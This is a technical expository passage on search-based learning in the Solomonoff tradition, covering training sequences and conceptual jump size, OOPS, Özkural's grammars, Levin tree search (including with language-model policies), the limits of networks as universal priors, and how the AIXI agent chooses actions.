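The machine can also keep several solutions to each problem. If it has two for each of ten problems, it can combine them in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways. Solomonoff would compress every combination and predict with perhaps the thirty shortest, weighting each by $2^{-\text{length}}$. A solution that looked second-best may turn out to be the useful one, as squaring did in the example of operator induction. But with a hundred problems there would be about $10^{30}$ combinations, so the machine would need a way to find short ones without compressing them all.

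### Training sequences

The trainer's task is to order the problems so that the machine can solve each one with what it has learned from the earlier ones. Since the trainer knows a solution to each problem, he can calculate its conceptual jump size $T/P$, where $T$ is the time needed to test the solution and $P$ is its current probability. This is an upper bound, because the machine may find a faster solution that the trainer doesn't know.

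Consider a pair of simultaneous equations, $ax+by=e$ and $cx+dy=f$. The solution for $x$ is

$$x=\frac{ed-bf}{ad-bc}.$$

Suppose the machine has ten equally probable symbols, six for the given numbers and four for the arithmetic operations, and writes each operation after the numbers it applies to. The formula then takes 15 symbols, so $P=10^{-15}$. If a test takes a microsecond, $T/P$ is 32 years.

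Solomonoff describes a "top down" way to shorten such jumps. We break the known solution into simpler functions, invent a problem for each of them, and present the problems in reverse order. Here the numerator and the denominator have the same form, a product of two numbers minus another product. The machine can learn this function first and store it under a new symbol, D. It can then use D to compute the numerator, and store that as N:

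| Problem | Program | Available symbols | $T/P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute $ad-bc$ | a d Mul b c Mul Sub | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Compute $ed-bf$ | e b f d D | 11 | 0.16 seconds |
| Solve for $x$ | N a b c d D Div | 12 | 36 seconds |

The three jumps together take less than a minute. If the trainer leaves out the second problem, the third takes about three days. A "bottom up" sequence would start from the ten original symbols and move on to simple combinations of whatever the machine has learned, without aiming at a particular final problem.

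In his working notes on Levin search, *LevinSearch79*, Solomonoff (1979) hoped to keep each jump to about ten bits, or perhaps twenty. A search would then take about a thousand times as long as one test, or about a million times as long with twenty bits. The jumps in the table have 17 to 25 bits, while the direct route has 50. Solomonoff later said that faster computers had made training sequences easier to write, because they permit larger jumps. But he warned against using the extra speed to solve hard problems on a poorly trained machine. The early problems are meant to put problem-solving information into the machine, and success without that training would reflect progress in hardware.

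Conceptual jump size also helps with debugging. If the machine fails on a problem with a known solution, the trainer can see whether $T$ is too large or $P$ too small. A faster computer reduces $T$, and giving the machine an easier problem first may raise $P$. If $P$ doesn't rise for later problems as training goes on, the machine isn't learning.

Solomonoff worked mainly on elementary algebra, from evaluating expressions to solving simple equations. He planned to continue with calculus and then English sentences about algebra. He also suggested using G. S. Carr's collection of theorems, from which Srinivasa Ramanujan had learned much of his mathematics, and the definitions of operations in mathematical software.

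### Phase 2, and a machine that improves its own guide

Phase 1 of the project is learning from inputs and outputs. Phase 2 adds time-limited optimisation, such as spending ten minutes finding the shortest route we can for a travelling salesman. The solution to such a problem is a program that takes the problem, the time limit and the results of earlier trials, and produces the next trial.

Learning which methods are good takes longer here than in Phase 1. Testing 1,000 methods for ten minutes each takes about a week, and the machine has to compare scores because no trial is simply right or wrong. Solomonoff noted both complications in 1979.

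Updating the guide is a problem of the same kind, because the machine has to find, within a time limit, a predictor that encodes the earlier solutions in as few bits as possible. A Phase 2 machine can therefore work on its own guide as one of its regular problems. In the 1979 notes, one machine solves problems and a second looks for regularities in the first one's successful programs. Solomonoff planned to do the second machine's work himself until the first could take over. He saw no logical difficulty in a machine improving a description of part of itself, because the machine does not have to be told that the data describe part of itself.

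At Whistler he went further and said that Levin search would let the entire system "effectively replace itself" with a more efficient one. But Levin search finds a better predictor in reasonable time only if the predictor has a short description in terms of what the machine already knows. The conceptual jump to a new predictor must therefore be small, like any other. In his 1979 list of "major problems", Solomonoff admitted that he hadn't worked out a training sequence that would lead the machine to linear regression, the standard way of fitting a straight line to data.

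Code length is also an incomplete score for a guide, because a predictor that compresses better may be so slow that the whole search takes longer. Solomonoff says that choosing a compressor means weighing speed against compression. The machine would have to make the same trade-off using only evidence from past problems, although future problems are harder.

Part of the pressure for speed is automatic, because only solutions that met their time limits enter the record, and so only functions that helped to produce fast programs gain probability. In 1979 Solomonoff hoped that the machine would acquire its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in this way, though he called this part of the plan "a bit vague in my mind".

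### "Adequate for designing a true AGI"

Solomonoff concludes in the 2010 paper that we have methods for designing training sequences, updating the guide and measuring learning. He writes that these three techniques "are adequate for designing a true AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If the machine doesn't learn adequately, he says, either the jumps in the training sequence are too large or the update fails to recognise important functions and when to use them.

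That is useful advice for someone building the machine, but it makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because one can blame any failure on the training sequence or the update. A working machine would make the claim more convincing. In 1986 Solomonoff conceded that "very little has been programmed". The only program he had written specifically for the system compressed text. *Gigamachine* (2017) describes an early implementation of the Phase 1 machine and says that much work on the full system remained.

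The update is the weakest of the three parts. The jumps in the table are small only because the machine turned $ad-bc$ into a function D that works on any four numbers. PPM would instead raise the probability of the exact string "a d Mul b c Mul Sub" after the machine found $ad-bc$. The numerator needs the same pattern with two letters changed, and PPM can't leave places open for other letters.

The same difficulty affects problems outside the training sequence, which are Solomonoff's main test of whether a sequence is good. Suppose we ask for $y$, which is $(af-ec)/(ad-bc)$. With the twelve symbols from the table, all equally probable, the program is 11 symbols long and $T/P$ is more than eight days. If the update had also stored "divide by $ad-bc$" as a thirteenth symbol, the program would be six symbols long and $T/P$ would be about five seconds.

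Solomonoff acknowledges that PPM recognises useful subfunctions only to some extent. He says the necessary changes are easy to specify in theory but seem hard to implement with any speed. Among the alternatives he examined, genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination, can discover functions that call themselves, but it is very slow. The harder problems took a cluster of 1,000 Pentium computers about a month. Echo state networks (a fast kind of neural network) and support vector regression (accurate but slow) can't discover such functions.

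Merging the guides of machines that had studied different subjects wouldn't fill the gap either, because a simple merger gives each guide a weight in each context but doesn't combine functions from different machines into new ones. Solomonoff quotes John von Neumann's remark that ten experts in the same room are good for a difficult problem, but ten experts in the same head are far better.

Calculating $T/P$ is straightforward with plain Levin search, but Solomonoff says that with certain modified versions, designing the training sequence can become as difficult as teaching people. He also expects to find leaps in human learning that we don't know how to divide into smaller steps. The trainer can then simplify the problem or add related ones as hints. If that fails, he can perform what Solomonoff calls "brain surgery" and program the missing function directly into the language, though the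 machine then doesn't learn that step itself.

Even a successful training sequence depends heavily on the trainer's knowledge. In the algebra example, the search time fell from 32 years to less than a minute because somebody who knew the answer chose the two preparatory problems. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* includes a suggestion from Alex Solomonoff for learning things that no trainer knows. The machine would run short Levin searches on all the data it could find and use the occasional regularities it discovered as its training sequence. Someone would first have to divide the data into manageable pieces. There are countless ways to do this, and leaving the choice to the machine would require still more undirected search. The notes acknowledge that this would be very slow.

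## Systems built on learned search distributions

Solomonoff programmed very little of his design, but other researchers have built searches that learn from the problems they solve. One of the first was adaptive Levin search, which Schmidhuber developed with Zhao and Wiering in the 1990s. When it finds a program that works, it raises that program's probability according to a fixed learning rate and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. The next search uses the new probabilities. Schmidhuber (2004) reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that a restricted version handled tasks in which the learner observes only part of its environment, and which traditional reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards) could not solve.

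The update can also slow down later searches. Each search is nearly optimal for the probabilities it starts with, but nothing limits how far earlier updates can lower a program's probability. If every update multiplies the probability of unrelated programs by 0.9, then after fifty updates, finding one of them takes about 200 times as long as it would have at the start. The designer also fixes the update rule in advance, so the system can't learn a better one.

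### OOPS

Schmidhuber's next system, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), learns without lowering the probability of other programs. After solving a task, it freezes the successful program by storing it in memory that later programs can read but not change. The programming language has instructions for calling frozen programs and for copying them to a work area, where a new program can edit and run the copy.

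Freezing a new solution doesn't lower the probability of other programs, because the programs that call it were already among the candidates. For example, when OOPS has frozen only two solutions, the program "call the third frozen solution" stops with an error. Once OOPS freezes a third, the same program works, and its probability hasn't changed. The drawback is that the search spends time on such programs from the beginning, even before there are any solutions to reuse.

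OOPS runs a program while writing it, picking a new instruction only when execution reaches the end of the code. It picks each instruction using a table of probabilities, which the running program can change. The first few instructions can therefore make the right continuation much more probable. Schmidhuber calls this metasearching. The program's probability is the product of the probabilities its instructions had when OOPS picked them. When the running time exceeds this probability times the current time limit, OOPS undoes the effects of the last instruction and tries a different one, so it doesn't have to rerun the part that the two programs share.

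For the $n$-th task, OOPS divides its time equally between two searches. One tries only programs that extend the most recent solution, and the other starts afresh. A fresh program has to solve all $n$ tasks, but an extended one needs testing only on the new task, because the frozen solution already solves the first $n-1$ tasks without reaching the added instructions.

If a program solves the tasks in $k$ steps and has probability $P$, OOPS finds a solution within about $8k/P$ steps. Running two searches, doubling the time limit from a low starting value, and undoing changes each contribute a factor of two to the 8. Schmidhuber expects the total factor on a real computer to be below 100.

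### Sixty tasks in four days

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, using a spare peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves, which for 30 disks is more than a billion. But a short program can produce all of them. It moves the top $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it, using the same procedure for the smaller stacks.

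The system began with 73 instructions in a language modelled on FORTH. Of these, 61 were basic operations such as arithmetic, copying and calling functions, and seven were short programs composed from them. The last five were specific to the tasks, including three that moved a disk or exchanged the roles of two pegs. Schmidhuber also gave the system the number of disks and a symbol for each peg, and made a few instructions much more probable than the rest. He acknowledges that this is substantial prior knowledge. Even so, a week of searching on a personal computer didn't get beyond three disks.

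He then put 30 simpler tasks in front of the Hanoi tasks. Given $n$, the program had to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos. The total time after each advance was as follows:

| Task | Time since the start | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| One 1, one 2 | under a second | works only for $n=1$ |
| $n=2$ | 10 seconds | extension of the first |
| $n=3$ | 1 minute | further extension |
| $n=4$ and $n=5$ | about an hour | further extensions |
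| $n=6$ | 0.3 days | new recursive program |
| $n=7$ to 30 | 20 milliseconds later | same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | under a millisecond later | a single move |
| 2 disks | more than a day | new program |
| 3 disks | about 3 days | new recursive program |
| 4 to 30 disks | about 4 days | same program |

The first five solutions grew into a long patchwork. OOPS abandoned it at $n=6$ because a completely new program was quicker to find than another extension. The new program is recursive and works for every $n$. OOPS reserves half of its search time for fresh programs, and without this it might have kept extending the old code.

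### How much the easier tasks helped

The Hanoi solver has ten instructions. It doesn't call the earlier program for ones and twos, but its first three instructions raise the probability of every instruction that appears in that program, including those for defining and calling a recursive procedure. These three have a combined probability of about 0.003 and raise the probability of the other seven from $4.5\times10^{-14}$ to about $3\times10^{-8}$, so the whole program has a probability of $9.3\times10^{-11}$. This is about 2,000 times the probability of the seven without the increase, a difference of 11 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that the search is about 1,000 times faster as a result, taking a few days instead of several years.

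The saving depends on Schmidhuber having favoured certain instructions at the start, including the one that boosts earlier code. If we repeat his calculation with all 73 instructions equally probable at the start, the seven instructions alone have a probability of $1/73^7$, or $9\times10^{-14}$. The shortest way to boost the earlier program takes two instructions, with a probability of $1/73^2$, and raises the probability of the other seven to about $10^{-11}$. Together, all nine have a probability of about $2\times10^{-15}$, some fifty times lower than without the boost. So the system could benefit from its first 30 tasks in this way only because its designer had made the boost more probable from the start.

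Schmidhuber compares OOPS with several other methods. A reinforcement learner from 1986 solved the puzzle for up to three disks, and a learning system based on if-then rules reached five in 1985. Planning programs, which search through sequences of moves without learning, tended to fail above 15. But a planner has to find every move, whereas OOPS only has to find a program that generates them, and for this puzzle the program stays the same length however many disks there are. The comparison is good evidence for searching among programs when the solution is long and regular. It is weaker evidence for OOPS in particular, since any search that found the recursive program would also have solved all 30 instances.

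OOPS doesn't generate easier tasks, so it depends on a trainer as much as Solomonoff's machine does. Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. Useful code also becomes harder to pick out as the store grows. If 1,000 frozen programs are equally easy to refer to, specifying one takes about ten bits, which multiplies the search time by about 1,000. The method must also be able to reset its environment after each failed program, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a physical robot.

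Faster hardware would help only up to a point. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical speed limit, might in one minute find an additional 200-bit program that takes $10^{20}$ steps to run. An additional 300-bit program of this kind would remain out of reach for centuries.

### Özkural's grammars

Eray Özkural's systems are closer to Solomonoff's plan, because they revise a guiding distribution after each solution. They generate programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and a grammar with a probability for each rule defines the distribution. For example, an expression might be a procedure call with probability 0.5, a variable with probability 0.3 or a number with probability 0.2. If one call in ten is a multiplication and $x$ is the only variable, the expression `(* x x)` has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0045.

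Solomonoff had suggested PPM, the text compressor, as a predictor. Özkural tried a related compressor on a set of programs, and *Gigamachine* reports that most of the programs it then generated were not even grammatical. A grammar avoids this problem. Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, describes four ways of updating it:

- The first moves each rule's probability towards the frequency of the rule in past solutions. The new value is one eighth of the observed frequency plus seven eighths of the old value. If a rule has probability 0.1 and accounts for half of the relevant choices in the solutions, it rises to 0.15.
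- The second adds each solution to the grammar as a function that later programs can call. The newest one gets half of the probability available for calling earlier solutions.
- The third extracts programming idioms by cutting off the ends of a solution's syntax tree. From `(* x x)`, for instance, it can get the pattern "multiply a variable by a variable".
- The fourth looks for fragments that occur at least twice in the stored solutions and adds them as ready-made expressions.

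The idioms have places left open for other letters, which PPM lacked when Solomonoff's machine had to generalise from $ad-bc$. But the grammar fills each place independently, so the pattern from `(* x x)` doesn't record that both variables were the same.

Özkural ran the same problems with the updates switched on and off, on 144 processor cores. In the longer of his two training sequences, the system had to find six functions from two to four examples each. The search times in seconds were:

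| Function | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 16 | about 15 |
| Sum of two numbers | 20 | 8 |
| Test for zero | 8 | 3 |
| Fourth power | about 1,760 | 6 |
| Logical NAND | 3,497 | 210 |
| Logical XOR | 1,849 | 4 |
| Whole sequence | 7,150 | 245 |

The whole sequence took 29 times as long without the updates. Nearly all the savings came from the last three functions. The solution for the fourth power applies the stored square function twice, which reduces its conceptual jump size by a factor of about 2,100, or 11 bits. The search time fell by a factor of only 272. On a shorter sequence of three problems, the updates saved less than half the total time.

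This experiment measures learning more cleanly than the Hanoi experiment because only the updates changed. It is also very small, with programs of a line or two and problems in a helpful order. The desktop version that *Gigamachine* describes had only two of the four updates. Its search for the factorial function got through the first four examples, but Özkural stopped it after more than a day on the fifth.

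The grammar's probabilities depend on earlier solutions but not on the examples that define the new problem, so after learning XOR, the system favours XOR whether the next problem is about logic or arithmetic. The rule for stored solutions could also cause trouble in the sequences of millions of problems that Özkural has in mind. Each new solution takes half of the available probability, so by that rule alone, a solution that goes unused for the next twenty problems is left with less than a millionth of the total. The frequency update can raise that share again, but only after a search uses the solution.

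### Levin tree search

A neural network can take the problem into account. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) uses one to guide a search for sequences of actions rather than programs. The problems it considers have a single agent and no randomness, like most puzzles. The network is a policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in the current state. The probability $\pi(n)$ of a sequence of actions $n$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

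A search that always tries the most probable sequences first may never reach the goal. Suppose that the first action leads with probability 1/2 into an endless corridor with only one way to go. Every position in the corridor then has probability 1/2. If the goal is in the other direction and has probability 1/4, the search goes down the corridor forever.

Levin tree search instead examines positions in order of increasing

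$$\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)},$$

where $d(n)$ is the number of positions on the path to $n$, including the start. The depth plays the role of the running time in Levin search. A corridor position at depth $d$ now costs $2d$, and a goal at depth 3 with probability 1/4 costs 12, so the search enters at most five corridor positions before it reaches the goal.

The search examines at most $d/\pi$ positions, where $d$ and $\pi$ are the depth and probability of the cheapest solution. Let $c$ be the cost of that solution. When the search reaches it, no explored path has an end that costs more than $c$, so a path whose end has probability $p$ contains at most $cp$ positions. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) compares the probability to a litre of water poured in at the root and divided at every fork. The amounts at the ends add up to at most one litre, so the paths together contain at most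 $c$ positions. The bound no longer includes a factor of two for doubling the time limit, because the search keeps every open position in memory.

For a puzzle with four possible actions at each step and a 30-action solution, the bound is about 25,000 positions if the policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.8. If the policy treats all actions as equally probable, the bound is about $4\times10^{19}$ positions.

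Bad guidance makes a long search unavoidable. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) proves that, for a closely related cost, more than $(\theta-1)/B$ positions have a cost of at most $\theta$ if the policy always divides all of its probability among the available actions. Here $B$ is the average number of actions at those positions. With four actions per position, a search must examine at least roughly 250,000 positions before it goes beyond a cost of one million.

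### Results on Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. Orseau and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning for 3.5 billion steps. The network solved about 65 percent of the levels when it sampled actions from its own probabilities. Levin tree search with the same kind of network solved all 1,000 test levels. With equal probabilities for all actions and a cap of 100,000 positions per level, the search solved only 88.

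LAMA, an established planning program that relies on a general estimate of the distance to the goal, also solved every level. It examined about 3.2 million positions in all, compared with 6.6 million for Levin tree search. More than half of the positions Levin tree search examined came from two levels for which the policy was a poor guide. On the other 998 levels, it examined only about 2.7 million, against 3.1 million for LAMA. Levin tree search also found shorter solutions, averaging 40 moves instead of 52. The search totals count positions rather than seconds, and they exclude training.

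The policy's worst mistake is giving a necessary action a probability near zero. Giving one percent weight to a uniform choice at every step reduced the total from 6.6 to 5.0 million positions. Averaging two whole policies with equal weight also helps, since the resulting bound is at most twice that of the better policy. Solomonoff's machine gets the same kind of protection by spending a share of its time on plain Levin search.

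The bound depends on the best single solution, which makes it too pessimistic when there are many solutions. Suppose all sequences of $d$ binary choices are equally probable and half of them solve a problem. Levin tree search then examines at least $2^d$ positions, because it works through all shorter sequences first. Drawing sequences at random takes on the order of $d\log d$ steps. In Sokoban, where good sequences are rare, the random methods solved at most about 90 percent of the levels.

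### Learning the guide and shortening the jumps

The 2018 policy didn't learn from the search. Later systems often train their policies with a method called Bootstrap, described in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025). It starts with a random network and tries to solve a set of training problems, with a limit on the number of positions searched for each. The network improves with each round, and if a full pass solves nothing new, the limit goes up. This is adaptive Levin search with a network in place of a table of probabilities. The trainer doesn't have to order the problems by difficulty, because the search solves whichever ones are easy for the current network within the limit. The set still has to contain some problems that a nearly random search can solve.

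Orseau and Lelis added an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (2023) gives their cost as

$$\frac{d(n)+h(n)}{\pi(n)},$$

where $h(n)$ is the estimate. Two positions at depth 10 with probability 0.01 both cost 1,000 in Levin tree search. If one seems to be 5 steps from the goal and the other 40, their costs become 1,500 and 5,000.

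Much larger savings are possible if the search can divide a problem into parts. Suppose a solution takes 40 binary choices and the policy gives both options equal probability at each one, so that $d/\pi$ is about $4.5\times10^{13}$. If we knew the correct halfway position, we could search for it first and then start again from there. The combined bound for the two searches would be about $4.4\times10^7$, a million times smaller. Solomonoff's training sequences shorten conceptual jumps for the same reason.

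The right halfway position isn't known in advance. Some systems use a network to generate explicit subgoals, which takes a lot of computation. The "rerooting" version of Levin tree search uses a function called the rerooter to divide a problem into subtasks only implicitly. The first work on this version proved guarantees for rerooters that were already supplied. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) presents ways to learn them. One design groups similar states into clusters, another uses estimates of the remaining cost, and a third combines the two. The paper reports that these methods work in complex environments where searches with explicit subgoals fail, and need less training than any earlier method on the domains tested.

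### Language models as the guide

A language model has the same form as Solomonoff's ideal guide $G(I,x)$. Given a problem and the beginning of an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The input can also include earlier problems and their solutions.

These probabilities multiply over a long answer, so small differences per token become large. If the model gives each of the 200 tokens of a correct program a probability of 0.99, the whole program has a probability of about 0.13. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about $7\times10^{-10}$.

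*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses a language model as the policy for Levin tree search. The search is over chains of reasoning steps, such as moves in a puzzle or inferences in a proof, rather than programs. At each position the model generates up to three possible next steps, and the search continues from the position with the smallest ratio of depth to probability. The model produces the probabilities along with the text, so the search doesn't need a separate query to evaluate which steps look promising.

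They compared this with depth-first search, which follows the most promising step as far as it goes before considering an alternative. If the first step has two options with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, depth-first search may explore everything below the first option before it tries the second. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Levin tree search solved 70.4 percent of a set of logic problems and depth-first search solved 49.0 percent. On block-stacking puzzles that need four moves, Levin tree search solved 28.6 percent and depth-first search solved 19.0 percent. On sorting five numbers, both solved 47 percent. Across all tasks and four small models, Levin tree search was never worse when depth-first search had just enough budget to finish every problem, though it fell slightly behind at some smaller budgets.

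Pendurkar and Sharon also adapt the bound, but it guarantees less here than in Sokoban. It covers only the steps that the model generated, so if none of the three samples is the right step, the search can't reach the solution below that step. The search also stops at the first complete answer, so the bound limits the time to reach an answer, which may be wrong. Levin's original method would test the answer and continue if it failed. Testing would be easy for block-stacking, but Pendurkar and Sharon assume that no reliable test is available in practice.

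The model stays fixed, so solving one problem does not help the system solve the next. Özkural's grammar does learn from solved problems, but it takes far less of each problem into account than this system's guide does.

### Can a network stand in for the universal prior?

A guide for a search only has to make good candidates probable. A more ambitious idea is to train a network until its forecasts approximate those of the universal prior $M$. We could run random programs on the reference machine, stop each after a fixed number of steps, and train the network to predict their outputs. Let $S$ be the distribution of these outputs and $Q$ the network's distribution. If we score each forecast by minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, the network's average loss exceeds the smallest possible loss by

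$$\mathbf{E}_S\left[\log_2\frac{S(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if $Q$ equals $S$. As we raise the step limit, $S$ approaches $M$ from below. Training therefore pushes the network toward $M$.

However, a small average loss is much weaker than dominance, which holds for every computable source. For example, a pattern whose only short program has 40 bits turns up about once in every trillion random programs. If the network needs 1,000 bits more than $S$ to encode this pattern, its average loss rises by only about a billionth of a bit, too little to detect in training. $M$ would learn the pattern after at most 40 wrong guesses, but the network may never learn it.

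A limited memory causes a similar failure. Suppose a network's input is only the last 10,000 symbols, and the sequence repeats a random block of 20,000 bits. $M$ predicts the sequence well once the block has begun to repeat. The network can't, because the previous occurrence of each bit is 20,000 symbols back, outside its input. Unless it learned that particular block in training, it predicts no better than chance.

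More training and a longer memory would fix these two examples, but they can't produce dominance. A trained network with a definite rule for computing its forecasts is a computable predictor, so Solomonoff's construction gives a computable sequence whose first $n$ bits the network assigns a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The source assigns those bits probability one, so the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds any constant as $n$ grows.

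The same argument limits what anyone could prove about language models. Training a language model reduces the number of bits needed to encode its data, which resembles the way a prior that favours short programs rewards compression. It might also be possible to prove that an infinite series of ever larger networks converges to $M$, since the limit need not be computable, but that wouldn't establish dominance for any network in the series or measure how far a given one is from the limit. Sterkenburg's objection to calling a system an approximation to $M$ therefore applies to language models too.

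Program search can work without dominance. A network guides the search well if it gives high probability to solutions that are quick to test. We can measure this directly for each kind of problem, as Orseau and colleagues did with Sokoban.

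## How AIXI uses a conditional universal distribution to choose actions

AIXI is Hutter's proposal for how an agent should act when it doesn't know how its environment works and can't reset it. A program search such as OOPS can discard a failed candidate, reset its environment and start again, but an agent that drives a car or trades shares can't, because each action affects what it sees next and which rewards it can still get.

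### The loop of actions and percepts

In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. The agent's policy is the rule that determines each action from the history so far, $h_{<k}=a_1e_1\dots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$. The goal is to collect as much total reward as possible by the final cycle $m$.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* models the agent and the environment as Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't access. The environment has to write the percept $e_k$ before it can read the action $a_{k+1}$, so a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. Hutter calls such an environment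 chronological.

### The best policy for a known environment

Suppose the agent knows the probability $\mu(e\mid ha)$ of each percept $e$ after a history $h$ and an action $a$. In the last cycle, it should choose the action with the highest expected reward. In the cycle before that, it also has to consider how much it can earn in the last one, which may depend on the percept it is about to receive. Working backwards in this way gives the value $V(h)$ of a history, the most reward that the agent can expect from then on:

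$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_e\big[r+V(hae)\big]\,\mu(e\mid ha),$$

where $r$ is the reward in $e$, and $V$ is zero after cycle $m$.

The agent has to plan for the whole sum of rewards because the next reward alone can be a poor guide. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, almost every move earns an immediate reward of zero.

If we substitute the formula for $V$ into itself until we reach cycle $m$, we get

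$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_k+\dots+r_m\big]\,\mu(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m}).$$

The maximum selects an action, and the sum averages over the percepts that may follow it. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. With ten possible actions, ten possible percepts and twenty cycles left, the calculation has $10^{40}$ branches. This is infeasible in practice, but a program can carry it out in principle if $\mu$ is computable.

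Many reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the environment has a manageable number of states and that the agent visits them repeatedly. For AIXI, the state is the complete history, which never occurs twice, so the agent can't learn by recording what happened the last time it was in the same state. It needs a model that generalises from one history to another.

### The AIXI formula

If $\mu$ is unknown, AIXI uses the universal mixture in its place. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) introduced the resulting agent, which chooses

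$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_k+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment. The reference machine $U$ runs $q$ with the actions $a_{1:m}$ as input, and $q$ prints percepts. The rightmost sum adds the weights of all programs that would respond to these actions with exactly these percepts. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this sum as the universal prior $M$ generalised to include actions.

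The first $k-1$ actions and percepts are the ones that actually occurred, so a program that contradicts them adds nothing to the sum. AIXI learns only by excluding these programs, which requires no separate rule. The later actions and percepts are possible futures. The square bracket gives the total reward for each future, and the alternating sums and maxima determine which action to take now. Dividing everything by the total weight of the programs that fit the history wouldn't change which action is best, because that weight is the same for every action.

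The 2000 paper also gives an equivalent form. The agent considers every policy $p$ that fits its past actions and follows the one with the largest

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq},$$

where $q$ runs over the programs that fit the history and $V^{pq}$ is the reward that $p$ would collect from $q$ in the remaining cycles. A policy fixes in advance how the agent will respond to every possible percept. Since it can specify the response to each percept separately, choosing the best policy now gives the same result as waiting for each percept and then choosing the best action.

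$m$ is the only thing left to choose besides the reference machine and the sets of possible actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows with an example how an infinite $m$ can go wrong. For every $\sqrt l$ consecutive days of work, an agent may take $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring a reward. If it has 110 days in all, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it has 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. An agent with no last day can always gain by working a little longer first, so it never takes the holiday and never receives a reward, even if it knows the environment perfectly.

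One can instead give later rewards less weight, or let the agent look ahead by some multiple of its current age. Hutter was unsure whether the choice would matter much.

### When it pays to explore

Suppose the mixture contains only two environments, A with weight $2^{-2}$ and B with weight $2^{-4}$, so their normalized probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The agent can choose action L, which gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, or action R, which gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A.

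If $n$ cycles remain and the agent always chooses L, it collects $0.6n$. If it starts with R, the first reward reveals which environment it is in. In B it continues with R and collects $n$ in total. In A it gets nothing in the first cycle and then switches to L. The expected total is

$$\tfrac15\,n+\tfrac45\times0.6\,(n-1)=0.68n-0.48.$$

This exceeds $0.6n$ only if $n$ is greater than 6:

| Cycles left | Always L | R first |
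|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 12 | 13.12 |

When more than six cycles remain, the agent tries R immediately. L gives the same reward in both environments, so it provides no information, and each cycle of delay lowers the expected total reward by 0.08.

The agent explores because the maximum for the second cycle comes after the sum over percepts in the first, even though the formula includes no reward for curiosity. This order lets the second action depend on the first percept, so the agent can plan to continue with R if R was rewarded and otherwise change to L. If the agent had to commit to a complete list of actions beforehand, each R on the list would have an expected reward of 0.2 and each L would have 0.6, so it would choose L throughout, however many cycles it had.

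An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would expect to collect $0.68n$. Without that knowledge, it would expect to collect 0.48 less in total, whether it runs for ten cycles or ten million.

If the description of B is $d$ bits longer than that of A, then A is $2^d$ times as probable, and the same calculation shows that R is worth trying when

$$n>1.5\times2^d.$$

Here $d$ is 2, so the threshold is six cycles. If $d$ were 20, the agent would try R only if more than about 1.6 million cycles remained. The weights therefore affect both what the agent predicts and which predictions it tests.

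*From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts this kind of exploration with the common reinforcement learning method of giving the agent a bonus for anything novel. Suppose a third action displayed a new random picture every time and had no other effect. A learner with a novelty bonus might keep choosing it, whereas AIXI would have no reason to. AIXI also stops exploring when it is certain enough. For example, if R gives no reward, the weight of B falls to zero and the agent chooses L from then on.

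### Why the agent's own choice is not evidence

AIXI conditions on the two parts of its history in different ways. Percepts are data, as in sequence prediction, so a program that doesn't reproduce them drops out. Actions are inputs, like side information on an auxiliary tape, and a program can read them without having to predict them. We can write the mixture as

$$\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

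with a double bar to separate the percepts from the actions. Unlike the auxiliary tape for a search problem, this input arrives one action at a time, and a program has to print each percept before it can read the next action. Otherwise, today's percept could depend on what the agent will do tomorrow.

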